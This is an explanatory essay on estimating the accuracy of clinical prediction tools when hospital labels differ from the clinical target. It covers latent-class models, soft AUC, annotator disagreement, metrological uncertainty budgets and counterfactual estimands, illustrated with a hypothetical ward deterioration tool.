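Assuming conditional independence puts the tool's accuracy very near the top of its possible range. Obradović's more cautious assumption, the "tendency to wrongly agree", is that when the label is wrong about a patient, the tool is at least as likely to make the same mistake as to get the patient right. If that holds both for patients who would deteriorate and for those who would not, the ward tool's accuracy is between 82.1% and 88.0%. The original 88% is then the highest possible accuracy, whereas under independence it was an underestimate.

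Obradović's own examples are physical tests, which can share errors because they use the same sample. For example, Abbott's BinaxNOW antigen test for Covid missed 15.4% of the people who were positive on the reference PCR test, according to the final results of the study behind its emergency authorisation. Obradović assumes, from published estimates, that PCR gives no false positives but misses 10% of infections. Under those assumptions, the antigen test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%.

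Under conditional independence, the miss rate would have stayed at 15.4%, because every PCR positive would be a real infection and the antigen test would do equally well on the infections that PCR missed. But 15.4% is outside the possible range, because too few people were positive on the antigen test and negative on PCR. Sampling error aside, the data contradict independence if PCR's error rates are as Obradović assumes. A simple physical explanation is that when a swab from an infected person picks up no virus, both tests will miss the infection.

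A trained tool can pick up the labels' errors even more directly, because its developers built it to reproduce the labels. The number of errors it repeats varies between tools. Developers can reduce the problem by labelling the test patients with a different method from the one used in training, ideally one that makes different errors.

### Estimating error rates from repeated ratings

The developers still need a source for the label's 90% and 95%. Measuring them directly would require a better reference standard, whose own error rates would be in doubt. Obradović suggests using evidence from autopsies, laboratory studies and patients' response to treatment to estimate a range of plausible values instead of exact ones. The accuracy range reported for the tool then has to allow for all of those values.

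Latent-class models take another route, estimating everybody's error rates from repeated ratings of the same patients. Suppose several reviewers each read a patient's notes and record 1 if they think the patient would have deteriorated and 0 if not. Reviewer $j$ has an unknown sensitivity $a_j$ and specificity $c_j$. If their errors are conditionally independent, the probability of a particular set of answers $x_1,\dots,x_R$ is

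$$\pi\prod_{j=1}^{R} a_j^{x_j}(1-a_j)^{1-x_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{R}(1-c_j)^{x_j}c_j^{1-x_j}.$$

The developers fit the model by finding the prevalence and error rates that best reproduce how often each set of answers occurs. Two reviewers are too few because their four possible pairs of answers give only three independent frequencies, and there are five unknowns. Three reviewers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Four reviewers give 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the developers can also check how well the model fits. A method that Hui and Walter published in 1980 works with two tests by using two groups of patients with different prevalence, but it assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups.

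It may seem odd that anyone could learn who is right just from who agrees. The explanation is that, under conditional independence, reviewers' answers are correlated only because they are looking at the same underlying truth. If $J_j = a_j + c_j - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who guesses, then the covariance between two reviewers' answers is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \pi(1-\pi)J_iJ_j.$$

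Three reviewers give three such equations. A reviewer whose answers are only weakly related to everyone else's must have a low $J$. The rates of positive answers and the frequency of three-way agreement then determine the prevalence and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The one remaining ambiguity is that the model would fit equally well with the two states swapped and every reviewer worse than chance. Researchers resolve this by assuming that reviewers are mostly better than chance.

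Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It allows for more than two diagnoses and gives every rater a table of error rates, showing how often they choose each diagnosis when each is the true one. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with the share of raters who chose each diagnosis, and treat it as the probability that the diagnosis is correct.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to estimate how common each diagnosis is and how often each rater makes each kind of error.
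3. Use Bayes' rule and the estimated error rates to recalculate the probabilities for every patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose that 20% of patients would deteriorate, and that the model has estimated one reviewer's sensitivity at 95% and specificity at 98%, and two others' at 60% and 80%. The strong reviewer says a patient would have deteriorated and the weaker two say not. The odds of deterioration are

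$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.95}{0.02}\times\left(\frac{0.40}{0.80}\right)^2 \approx 3,$$

which is a probability of about 75%. A majority vote would have made the label negative. Developers can also add the tool to the model as another rater and estimate its sensitivity and specificity directly, but they then have to assume that its errors are independent of everybody else's.

### When the reviewers share a blind spot

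Any agreement beyond chance counts as evidence of the truth in a latent-class model, so the model overestimates reviewers' accuracy when they make the same mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 ward patients would deteriorate under ordinary care, but a nurse intervened so early for 40 of them that their notes look the same as a healthy patient's. Three reviewers each recognise 90% of the other 160. They also flag 5% of the 800 who would have been fine and 5% of the 40 who were rescued, because they cannot tell these two groups apart. Their errors are otherwise unrelated.

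With enough data, the model will estimate a prevalence of 16%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, but the real prevalence is 20% and the reviewers' real sensitivity is (144 + 2)/200, or 73%. The model fits the answers perfectly, and adding more reviewers who read the same notes would not change its estimates. The model has correctly estimated how well reviewers recognise patients whose notes look bad, which is a different group from the patients who would deteriorate.

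Better models can allow for some dependence between errors, for example by assuming that some patients are harder for everyone to classify. The FDA warns that a good fit doesn't show which of these models is right, so the choice has to rest on knowledge of how the reviewers work.

### Scoring against a range of expert opinion

These corrections still assume that each patient has one true state. For some diagnoses, experts disagree so much that a single label may not be useful. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six skin pathologists separately reviewed 73 samples to distinguish a skin cancer from a viral wart. All six agreed on 43 samples. They split evenly on five, so a majority vote gives no answer, and on another four the majority chose wart although the original label was cancer.

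Some researchers would therefore keep the disagreement in the label. *The problem with the ‘truth’* proposes this for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. If three radiologists interpret a scan differently, the label would record the distribution of their opinions. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds a statistical reason for doing so. When the "right" answer is a majority opinion and certainty is low, an expert may score no better against it than someone labelling at random.

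Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, adapt the AUC to such labels. Let $p_i$ be the probability that patient $i$ has the condition, for instance the share of experts who said so, and number the patients from the highest risk score to the lowest. Then

$$\text{soft AUC} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} p_j(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i\,\sum_i(1-p_i)}.$$

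Each pair of patients is weighted by the probability that the higher-ranked one has the condition and the lower-ranked one does not. A pair on which the experts were unanimous therefore counts for more than one on which they were divided. If every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary AUC.

Lionetti and colleagues tested the idea mainly on one set of skin images, which students had rated, and two sets of chest X-rays read by experts. They took four existing image-recognition networks, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and compared how the networks ranked under ordinary and soft scores. For collapsed lung in one X-ray set, the network with the highest AUC, 0.958, fell to third place with a soft AUC of 0.903. The second-placed network's score barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.924, and it took the lead. For enlarged heart in the same set, all four networks kept their places.

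They also rescored ten models from a public leaderboard for the other X-ray set. For enlarged heart, the model with the highest AUC ranked sixth by soft AUC, only 0.004 behind the new leader. For fluid in the lungs, the leading models kept their places. The choice of score can change which model ranks first, but many of these differences are too small to matter much to a hospital.

When Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly resampled the annotations, soft AUC gave significantly more stable rankings than its ordinary version in three of nine tasks. Soft average precision, a related measure, did so in eight of nine. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, for example if all the annotators share a bias.

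A lower soft score also does not mean the ordinary score was inflated. For two patients with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even the best possible ordering has a soft AUC of only 0.81.

Using soft labels to estimate accuracy against a true state requires its own assumption, that once the label is known, the tool's output provides no further information about the patient's true state. This tends to underestimate a good tool's accuracy, because its output should help identify some of the incorrect labels. With the error rates above, a ward patient with a positive label has a 79% chance of belonging to the group who would deteriorate, and one with a negative label has a 2% chance. Scoring the tool against these probabilities gives an accuracy of 84.1%, whereas the correction gave 93.2% from the same table and error rates. Estimating only how often the tool would agree with a randomly chosen member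 of the panel doesn't require this assumption, but the result is again a measure of agreement.

### Disagreement among dermatologists

Vote shares from three or four experts are uncertain, since other experts might have voted differently. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) take this into account in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. Their data set had 16,225 skin cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, including 1,939 for testing. For each case, at least three dermatologists had looked at the photographs and ranked the diagnoses they thought possible, out of 419 conditions. Earlier work on these data had combined the rankings with a points system and used the top condition as the label.

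Stutz and colleagues instead use a statistical model that gives many plausible sets of weights for the conditions in each case. If $b$ stands for the dermatologists' rankings, $\lambda$ for a set of weights, and $C(x)$ for the three conditions that a classifier considers most likely, then

$$\text{uncertainty-adjusted accuracy} = \text{average over cases of } P\bigl(\text{top condition in } \lambda \text{ is in } C(x) \mid b\bigr).$$

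In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma and four listed hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier included both in its top three and scored at least 0.99. Another included hemangioma but left out melanoma, and scored 0.70 under one statistical model and 0.52 under the other. If the label had been just "hemangioma", both classifiers would have counted as correct.

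For at least a quarter of the test cases, the top condition was significantly uncertain. In the example that Stutz and colleagues examined most closely, a classifier's accuracy on the same test patients varied by up to 4 percentage points across plausible sets of weights. An ordinary confidence interval would not include this variation. The older points system typically gave higher accuracy than the adjusted measure. When the researchers required a classifier to get the whole set of two or three most likely conditions right, accuracy dropped sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

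Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most uncertain cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, finding few outright mistakes. This informal review suggests that better annotators would help only to a limited extent. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) had several dermatologists confirm suspected label errors in six image collections. This is a sensible way to deal with mistakes, but it cannot add information missing from the photographs.

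The method of Stutz and colleagues requires a value for how much to trust the annotators. They found no good way to estimate this, so they report results for a range of values. They also assume that annotators are conditionally independent, and warn that if the model is wrong, its probabilities may not approach the truth even with unlimited annotators.

### An earlier experiment with intensive-care consultants

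An earlier experiment showed how much a model can depend on who labels its training data. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used grades that 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each given to the same 60 sets of patient readings, from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). They trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another data set. Half of these records came from patients within an hour of leaving intensive care alive, and half from patients within an hour of dying there.

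The 11 models often disagreed, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.255. Combining all the consultants' grades by majority vote did not help much. A model trained on the majority grades scored 0.254 when A was counted as correct for patients who were discharged alive and E for those who died. The score rose to 0.438 when the majority vote included only consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well.

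Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that developers should check how learnable each expert's judgements are before combining them. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only sixty examples and a program that always answered A would have scored 0.5. A consultant can also be consistently wrong, so selecting for learnability may favour simple rules over good judgement. The experiment gives better evidence that a majority vote can hide large differences between experts and produce a poor label.

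### Correct labels and counterfactual targets

If the hospital traced every discharged patient and corrected every date, each label would accurately record whether the patient was transferred or died within seven days. Independent reviewers checking those events would all agree, and a latent-class model would estimate the label's error rate as zero. The correction would then leave the original 80% and 90% unchanged, and the patient whom the nurse rescued would still count as a false alarm.

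Tal argues that neither different labels nor different measures of fit would have revealed the problem in the pneumonia data. A close match to corrected labels can even indicate inaccuracy if the care patients received was very different from the care the decision maker has in mind.

The formulas work for any yes-or-no target, including a counterfactual one. The 90% and 95% at the start of the ward example, for instance, were error rates for deterioration under ordinary care. But the developers would need to know how often the records differ from events that never took place. A panel could try to judge this from the notes, but its members could easily share the blind spot of the three reviewers above. Independence would also be doubtful, because nurses decide whom to help from many of the same vital signs that the tool uses.

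## Reporting accuracy against the decision maker's target, with an uncertainty margin

Flawless records of transfers and deaths would still not tell the ward tool's developers how well it identifies patients who would deteriorate under ordinary care. Tal proposes that developers estimate accuracy against that target anyway, and publish the estimate with a margin for what they don't know about the gap. The argument has four premises:

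1. Labels stand in for the target. The target is usually a latent variable, one that nobody can observe directly and that people have to infer from data.
2. Clinicians usually want to know about a counterfactual, such as how different patients would fare under the same treatment.
3. Labels record what happened under the care that patients actually received, so even perfect labels can differ from the target.
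4. Clinicians understand "accuracy" as they would for a blood test, as closeness to the thing they want to know.

A match rate measures how often a tool agrees with its labels, rather than its accuracy against the target clinicians care about. Tal considers it misleading for developers to present this rate to clinicians as the tool's accuracy, "even if the labels themselves are highly reliable". Match rates are still useful to developers for internal checks, such as detecting overfitting, and may be good enough for low-stakes uses like shopping recommendations.

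The third premise is the most secure, and a little arithmetic shows how much it can matter. For a patient with features $x$, the recorded rate of bad outcomes is an average over the kinds of care $i$ that such patients receive:

$$P(O=1\mid x)=\sum_i P(O=1\mid x,i)\,P(i\mid x).$$

A clinician comparing patients wants to know each patient's risk under the same kind of care. Suppose patients with a very fast pulse have a 40% risk under ordinary care and a 10% risk with extra treatment, which 80% of them receive. Their recorded rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Mildly confused patients have a 20% risk under ordinary care and a 5% risk with extra treatment, but only 10% of them receive it, so their recorded rate is 18.5%. A model that predicted these recorded rates perfectly would rank the confused patients as higher risk, although their risk under ordinary care is half that of the patients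 with a fast pulse.

The fourth premise is a claim about how clinicians think, and Tal cites no survey or experiment to support it. It is plausible, but the argument needs it to show that the technical mismatch makes the report misleading.

### Does a match rate overstate accuracy?

The premises don't establish Tal's further claim that label-matching overestimates accuracy, because the gap between the label and the target can raise or lower the measured accuracy. Accuracy against the target is lower than agreement with the label only if the tool repeats more than half of the label's errors. Under conditional independence, the ward tool repeats about 6% of them, so the correction raised its figure to 93.2%.

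Agreement with the labels is certain to overstate a tool's accuracy only when that agreement is very high. Each label error the tool avoids produces a mismatch, so the tool cannot avoid more label errors than it has mismatches. If it has fewer than half as many mismatches as there are label errors, it must be repeating most of those errors. With 5.9% of labels wrong, overstatement is therefore certain once agreement passes about 97%. A tool that matched every label would be 94.1% accurate, but its developers would report 100%.

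Whether the 88% figure is too high or too low depends on why the labels are wrong. Tal's claim is most convincing when staff decide on treatment using features that are also inputs to the model, as they did with asthma in the pneumonia data. A weaker claim holds much more widely: reporting 88% with a sampling margin of 2 points far overstates how well the developers know the tool's accuracy.

### How laboratories measure a second that no clock can produce

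Tal takes the remedy from *metrology*, the science of measurement. Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the *measurand*. They distinguish its definition from its realisation, a physical system that approximately meets the definition. Accuracy in this sense is how close a measured value is to the measurand's value as defined. Nobody can know that value exactly, so every statement of accuracy has some uncertainty.

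The standard example is the second, defined as the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from one particular transition in an undisturbed caesium-133 atom. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the second in the SI* (2019), the official guide to applying the definition, specifies an atom at rest, free of electric and magnetic fields. No laboratory can fully meet these conditions, so the definition is counterfactual, much like a patient's risk under ordinary care.

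A few national laboratories build caesium clocks that come very close. They deal with the remaining differences roughly as follows:

1. They list the effects that shift the clock's frequency, such as the motion of the atoms and heat radiation from the surroundings.
2. They estimate the size of each shift from theory and extra experiments. For example, they run the clock with different densities of caesium atoms and work out what its frequency would be at zero density. If the shift is proportional to density, runs at densities $n$ and $2n$ give $f_0 = 2f(n) - f(2n)$.
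3. They correct the frequency for the estimated shifts, and include the uncertainty of each correction in the clock's total.
4. When they calibrate another clock against this one, they include this clock's uncertainty in the other clock's total.

By 2017 the best of these clocks had a relative uncertainty of almost one part in $10^{16}$, or about one second in 300 million years. Without the corrections, clocks calibrated in different laboratories would disagree, because each would reflect the peculiarities of its local standard. Tools scored against different hospitals' records have a similar problem, since care differs between hospitals. Tal argues that reporting accuracy against a common target would make results more reproducible.

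When laboratories calibrate a clock against the caesium standard, they include the standard's uncertainty in the clock's, even if the clock may be more accurate. According to BIPM, some clocks that use other atoms can be accurate to parts in $10^{18}$, but their official uncertainties are between parts in $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$ because laboratories had to determine their frequencies by comparison with caesium. The ward tool may likewise be more accurate than its labels, but its developers can demonstrate this only as far as their knowledge of the labels allows.

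Tal draws four lessons for machine learning:

- Labels operationalise a target and do not simply reflect it. Developers should ask what their labels actually record, what they intended the labels to record, and how that differs from the target as stakeholders define it.
- Target specification bias is separate from faulty tests and recording errors, so developers can fix those and still have it.
- It affects fairness as well as accuracy.
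- Reducing it takes knowledge of the medical setting. Developers and clinicians have to state what should stay equal across patients, and then test hypotheses about how real care departs from that.

The comparison with clocks is weakest in how the shifts are estimated. Metrologists can change the density of the atoms and run the clock again, but a hospital cannot withdraw extra care to see who deteriorates. Laboratories can also compare their clocks with each other, which may reveal a bad estimate. Tal acknowledges many differences between measurement and machine learning, and says only that the similarities make it reasonable to hope for some useful lessons.

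### Definitional uncertainty

Developers need to say exactly what the target is before they estimate how far the labels are from it. JCGM, the international committee responsible for metrology's main reference documents, uses the term *definitional uncertainty* for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the measurand (the quantity being measured). It is the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice for that measurand, and it changes whenever the detail of the definition changes.

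The accuracy required determines how much detail is enough. *Evaluation of measurement data: Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2008), usually called the GUM, gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Temperature and pressure slightly change the bar's length, so somebody measuring it to the nearest micrometre has to specify them, but somebody measuring it to the nearest millimetre does not.

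"Ordinary ward care" is a loose definition by this standard. It could mean checking vital signs every four hours or every twelve, with or without a doctor's visit when a nurse is worried. If two reasonable readings of the definition classify 20 of the 1,000 patients differently, the tool's accuracy could differ by up to 2 percentage points between them, however good the evidence about each patient. That difference is tolerable if the hospital wants accuracy to the nearest ten points, but not if it wants accuracy to the nearest point.

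The two targets in the pneumonia case, death under equal care and death at home, differ by much more. Tal also quotes the medical researchers Jessica Paulus and David Kent, who consider the true outcome of interest to be mortality under *ideal* care. The same model could have quite different accuracy figures under these definitions, and no single margin can replace choosing one of them.

### A budget for the ward tool

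Tal does not work out a margin for any clinical tool, so what follows applies the GUM's general rules to the invented one. An *uncertainty budget* is a table that lists each source of uncertainty in a result, its size and how the sources combine. Under JCGM's rules, every entry is a *standard uncertainty*, meaning that it takes the form of a standard deviation. Type A entries come from statistical analysis of repeated observations. Type B entries come from anything else, including published data and scientific judgement. If a result $y$ depends on independent inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ through a function $f$, the combined standard uncertainty $u_c$ is given by

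$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u^2(x_i).$$

Multiplying $u_c$ by a *coverage factor* $k$, typically between 2 and 3, gives a range that should contain most of the values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand.

For the ward tool, accuracy against the target is $m + g$, where $m$ is the long-run agreement with the label and $g$ is the effect of the label–target gap. The derivatives with respect to $m$ and $g$ are both 1, so the developers can square the two uncertainties, add them and take the square root to get the uncertainty of the sum. The uncertainty of $m$ comes from the usual sampling formula.

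For $g$, they have only a limit. With the label error rates assumed earlier (90% sensitivity and 95% specificity), the gap can move accuracy by at most 5.9 points in either direction. NIST's *Evaluating uncertainty components*, a web guide from the US national measurement institute, recommends a default for such cases. If there is no information to the contrary, one treats every value between the limits as equally likely. For limits of $\pm a$, the variance is then

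$$\int_{-a}^{a}\frac{x^2}{2a}\,dx = \frac{a^2}{3},$$

so the standard uncertainty is $a/\sqrt{3}$.

| Entry | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Type A) | √(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) | 1.0 |
| Label–target gap (Type B) | 5.9 / √3 | 3.4 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | √(1.0² + 3.4²) | 3.5 |
| Margin with $k = 2$ | 2 × 3.5 | about 7 |

The developers could report this as follows:

> We estimate that the tool classifies 88% of patients correctly, ± 7 percentage points (coverage factor 2). A classification is correct if it matches whether the patient would need intensive care or die within seven days if staff gave only ordinary ward care. Sampling contributes a standard uncertainty of 1.0 point, calculated from 1,000 test patients. The difference between hospital records and the target contributes 3.4 points, which is our judgement based on assumed error rates for the records.

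Only the sampling entry comes from counting. The developers chose the label's error rates, the even spread between the limits and the central value of 88%. They also decided to leave out the vagueness of "ordinary care". Including it as an even spread of 2 points either side would add an entry of 1.2 and widen the margin only slightly, to about 7.5.

Using a coverage factor of 2 to cover about 95% of the possibilities assumes a bell-shaped distribution, but the gap entry, which contributes most of the total uncertainty, has a flat one. Under the developers' assumptions, ±7 points would cover about 99% of the possibilities, and ±6 would cover about 95%.

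The choice of how to model the gap matters much more. In this table the data and the label's error rates stay the same, and only the assumption about how many of the label's errors the tool repeats changes:

| Share of the label's errors that the tool repeats | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anything from none to all, equally likely | 88% ± 7 |
| Anything from none to all, with shares near half most likely | 88% ± 5 |
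| At least half, with all such shares equally likely | 85% ± 4 |
| The share implied by conditional independence | 93% ± 2 |

The last two ranges don't overlap. The GUM assumes that whoever reports a result has already corrected it for every significant systematic effect they know about, and that the margin covers only the remaining uncertainty. Developers who think the tool has probably learned the label's errors should therefore lower the figure to about 85%, not leave it at 88% and widen the margin. Reporting 88% ± 7 suits developers who have no idea which way the gap goes.

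The budget is still useful for deciding what to do next. The gap accounts for 92% of the combined variance, so testing 100,000 patients would reduce the margin only from 7.1 points to 6.8, whereas evidence that the gap is at most 2 points would reduce it to about 3. JCGM advises gathering more data when an entry like this, based only on limits, contributes significantly to the total.

The method works less well for sensitivity, which matters more to a nurse worried about missed patients. The possible range given earlier was 67.3% to 100%. Treating all values in that range as equally likely and adding sampling error gives roughly 84% ± 20, which puts the upper limit above 100%. For sensitivity, reporting the range itself would be better.

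### The 2025 framework for classification models

The GUM deals with quantities, but a patient's diagnosis is a yes or no, not a quantity. The ward budget can still follow the GUM because an accuracy percentage is a quantity. Attaching an uncertainty to an individual prediction requires a different method, and Bilson, Cox and two colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, propose one in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025).

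They list five sources of uncertainty in a prediction:

- errors in the training data, including wrong labels;
- inputs that do not contain enough information to determine the class;
- the choice of model;
- the estimates of the model's parameters;
- measurement errors in the new patient's data.

The result is a probability for each possible class. A single number can summarise how spread out these probabilities are. The most common choice is entropy, which for $K$ classes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ is

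$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_K p_k.$$

A measure of the model's uncertainty is 0 when the model is certain of one class and 1 when all classes are equally likely. Bilson and colleagues compare seven such measures and find that they can differ a lot. For a patient with a 75% chance of having a condition, entropy is 0.81, while three of the other measures are 0.50. Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on the full set of probabilities when another calculation will use the result.

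Their medical example is a neural network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from the light sensor in a wearable device. The researchers had more than 100,000 25-second recordings from 134 people. They trained the network on 110 people and tested it on the other 24. To capture uncertainty about the network's parameters, they switched off random parts of it during training and prediction. The network's most probable class differed from the label in 20.9% of test recordings.

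That 20.9% is a rate of disagreement with the test labels. The framework includes wrong labels as a possible disturbance to training, but omits both wrong labels in the test set and any gap between correct labels and the clinician's target. It therefore covers the uncertainty of the classifier's output but not the uncertainty that Tal wants developers to report.

A model can predict the label with near certainty even when the label is far from the decision maker's target. If staff nearly always rescue a certain kind of ward patient, a well-trained model might correctly give such patients a 2% chance of a positive label. The entropy would be only 0.14, because the label is nearly certain, but the patients might still have a high risk under ordinary care. Tal acknowledged in 2023 that machine-learning methods for reporting this kind of counterfactual information were at an early stage, and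 this framework does not supply one.

### When people want to know different things

The same tool, used on the same patients, would need one accuracy figure for nurses and another for the manager who allocates intensive-care beds, because they need different predictions. A nurse wants to know who would deteriorate under ordinary care, while the manager wants to know who will need a bed, given whatever care the nurses provide. The transfer record is close to the manager's target, so 88% ± 2 may be a fair report of the tool's accuracy for the manager.

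Tal anticipates this problem, noting that patients, physicians, administrators, insurers and policymakers may specify the same target differently, and proposes an inclusive consultation about what the prediction is for. Clinical judgement is also needed to rule out comparisons that make no sense. For instance, there is little point in allocating resources to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults.

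Consultation could expose a disagreement about the target but may not settle it. If it doesn't, the honest course is to publish a separate figure for each target and say whom it is for. This takes more work, and it lets developers advertise whichever figure is highest. But reporting a single match rate also favours one group's target, usually without anybody having chosen it.

### Do fairness and accuracy still conflict?

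Tal argues that correcting target specification bias can make a model both fairer and more accurate. Clinicians who want to allocate care fairly want to know how patients would do without differences in treatment, so fairness is part of the target, and predictions that move towards it improve on both counts. In the pneumonia case, giving asthmatics priority would improve both fairness and accuracy. This differs from the trade-off many researchers expect, in which making a model fairer usually makes it less accurate because any adjustment for fairness pulls its predictions away from the labels.

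The ward tool can show the same effect. Suppose nurses watch patients with chronic lung disease closely and rescue ten whom the tool did not flag. Those ten have negative labels. If the developers adjust the tool so that it flags them, agreement with the label falls from 88% to 87%, while accuracy against the target rises by one point. Someone looking only at agreement would conclude that the fairness adjustment had lowered accuracy by a point.

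This works when the unfairness comes from the gap between label and target, but some fairness requirements are unrelated to that gap. A hospital might want the tool to catch the same share of deteriorating patients in every age group. If vital signs are less informative in older patients, the developers may have to flag many more of them, and the extra false alarms can reduce accuracy even against a perfectly measured target. Equal detection rates can't become part of the target, because they describe the tool's errors across groups, not the condition of any one patient.

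Tal expects a counterfactual target to highlight conflicts between conceptions of fairness, and does not claim that it settles what fairness means. So the trade-off disappears in some cases, and in others it becomes a disagreement about how to define the target, which clinicians and patients are more likely to notice.

### Is the margin false precision?

Most of the 7-point margin comes from a judgement about something nobody observed, although the figure may look like a measurement. JCGM defends such entries by arguing that judgement can be as reliable as statistics, particularly when there are few observations. With ten observations, for example, the estimated standard deviation of a single observation is itself uncertain by about 24%. Its guide also openly treats probability in Type B entries as a degree of belief.

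This defence is stronger for clocks than for hospitals. Metrologists have well-tested theories, and every comparison of results between laboratories tests their judgements. The ward developers' figure of 5.9 points would go untested unless somebody designed a study to test it.

The GUM also makes clear that a budget cannot include an effect nobody has thought of. If the Pittsburgh team had drawn up a budget before seeing the asthma rule, they might have included sampling error and missed deaths, but probably not the special treatment of asthmatics. The margin would have been narrow and would have made the model look safer. Tal's fourth lesson, that developers should look for such effects with the help of clinicians, readable models and causal methods, partly addresses this problem, but the margin will still omit any effect they don't find.

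A single margin also does not show which patients the errors affect. Suppose that all 59 of the ward tool's wrong labels belong to a group of 100 frail patients. The overall figure is still 88% ± 7, but if the tool repeats all of those errors, its accuracy for frail patients is at most 41%. Developers who suspect that a gap affects one group should therefore draw up a separate budget for that group.

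None of this makes it better to report 88% without a margin. Leaving the gap out of the budget assumes that it is zero, which is also a judgement and usually a worse one. But readers could mistake a margin based on guesswork for a measured one. The developers can reduce this risk by publishing the whole budget, marking which entries are judgements and showing how the result changes under other assumptions.

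### Making an argument instead of giving a number

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they can't observe intelligence directly to compare it with a test score. They ask instead about *construct validity*, which is whether a score supports the conclusions people draw from it about the underlying trait. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this idea to machine-learning benchmarks, which are shared data sets for scoring and ranking models.

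They adopt an account on which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the score itself. If $M$ is the measured performance, $A$ a set of further assumptions and $I$ the conclusion somebody wants to draw, the argument should have the form

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

The conclusion has to follow logically from the score and the assumptions together. The procedure has four steps, which the ward tool's developers could carry out like this:

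1. **State the intended conclusion.** Nurses can use the tool's flags to decide whom to watch more closely.
2. **List the conditions it needs.** The test patients must resemble future ones, the tool must perform similarly on other wards, transfer or death must adequately represent deterioration under ordinary care, and the score must reflect the harm done by missed patients and false alarms.
3. **Collect evidence for and against each condition.** This could include results for subgroups, other studies and what nurses know about who gets extra care.
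4. **Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.** A flag may be a reason to check a patient more often, while the absence of a flag is no reason to check less often.

The gap between label and target is mainly a problem of what Freiesleben and Zezulka call content validity: whether the data, the prediction problem and the measure represent the task people care about. The harm caused by different mistakes falls under consequential validity, and no margin around overall accuracy accounts for it.

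None of Freiesleben and Zezulka's three case studies is clinical, but they show how to narrow a conclusion. In one, researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Models scored about 11–14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model would be right in general. In another, the machine-learning weather model GraphCast beat the leading physical forecasting system on several standard measures. Those measures often give too little weight to errors on rare events such as storms, so the scores alone do not show that the model is ready for high-stakes use.

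Reporting rankings instead of absolute scores would not have helped in Pittsburgh, where the dangerous model would tend to outrank a corrected one. Rankings are a safe substitute only if the gap between the label and the target affects the competing models in much the same way, and the developers would also need evidence for that.

Tal also describes accuracy as a property of an inference, and holds that a label's adequacy depends on whether one can validly infer the target from it. The main difference from Tal's approach is in what the developers publish. A number with a margin lets a hospital compare two tools and commits the developers to a size for the gap. In a written argument, the developers can state that a tool is unsafe for one purpose and suitable for another, which no single margin can express, but two careful readers may disagree about how strong the argument is. If the ward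 tool's developers can defend the 5.9-point limit, they have good reason to publish the margin along with the argument for it. Otherwise, they should publish only the argument and the agreement figures.

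## Estimating accuracy under a stated counterfactual

The 5.9-point limit in the ward tool's budget came from assumed error rates. Statisticians in causal inference, who estimate what would happen under a different course of action, would rather estimate the gap from data on which patients got extra treatment and how the others fared. In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of a tool meant to guide treatment should name the decision it supports and then state the exact risk it estimates, including the treatment that risk assumes.

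For the ward tool, the estimand could be the chance that a patient with features $x$ would need intensive care or die within seven days if staff gave only ordinary ward care. This is written $P(Y^0=1\mid x)$, where $Y^0$ is the patient's outcome under ordinary care, whether or not they received it. The developers can then estimate how well the tool predicts $Y^0$.

### Two groups of ward patients

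Suppose staff know that the 100 patients in group A are at high risk, and treat 80 of them early. Another 100 patients, in group B, all get ordinary care.

| | Deteriorated after early treatment | Deteriorated under ordinary care | Deteriorated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Group B | no patients | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The labels make group A look slightly safer. But if its treated and untreated patients are comparable, half of the treated patients would also have deteriorated under ordinary care, so group A's risk is 50%.

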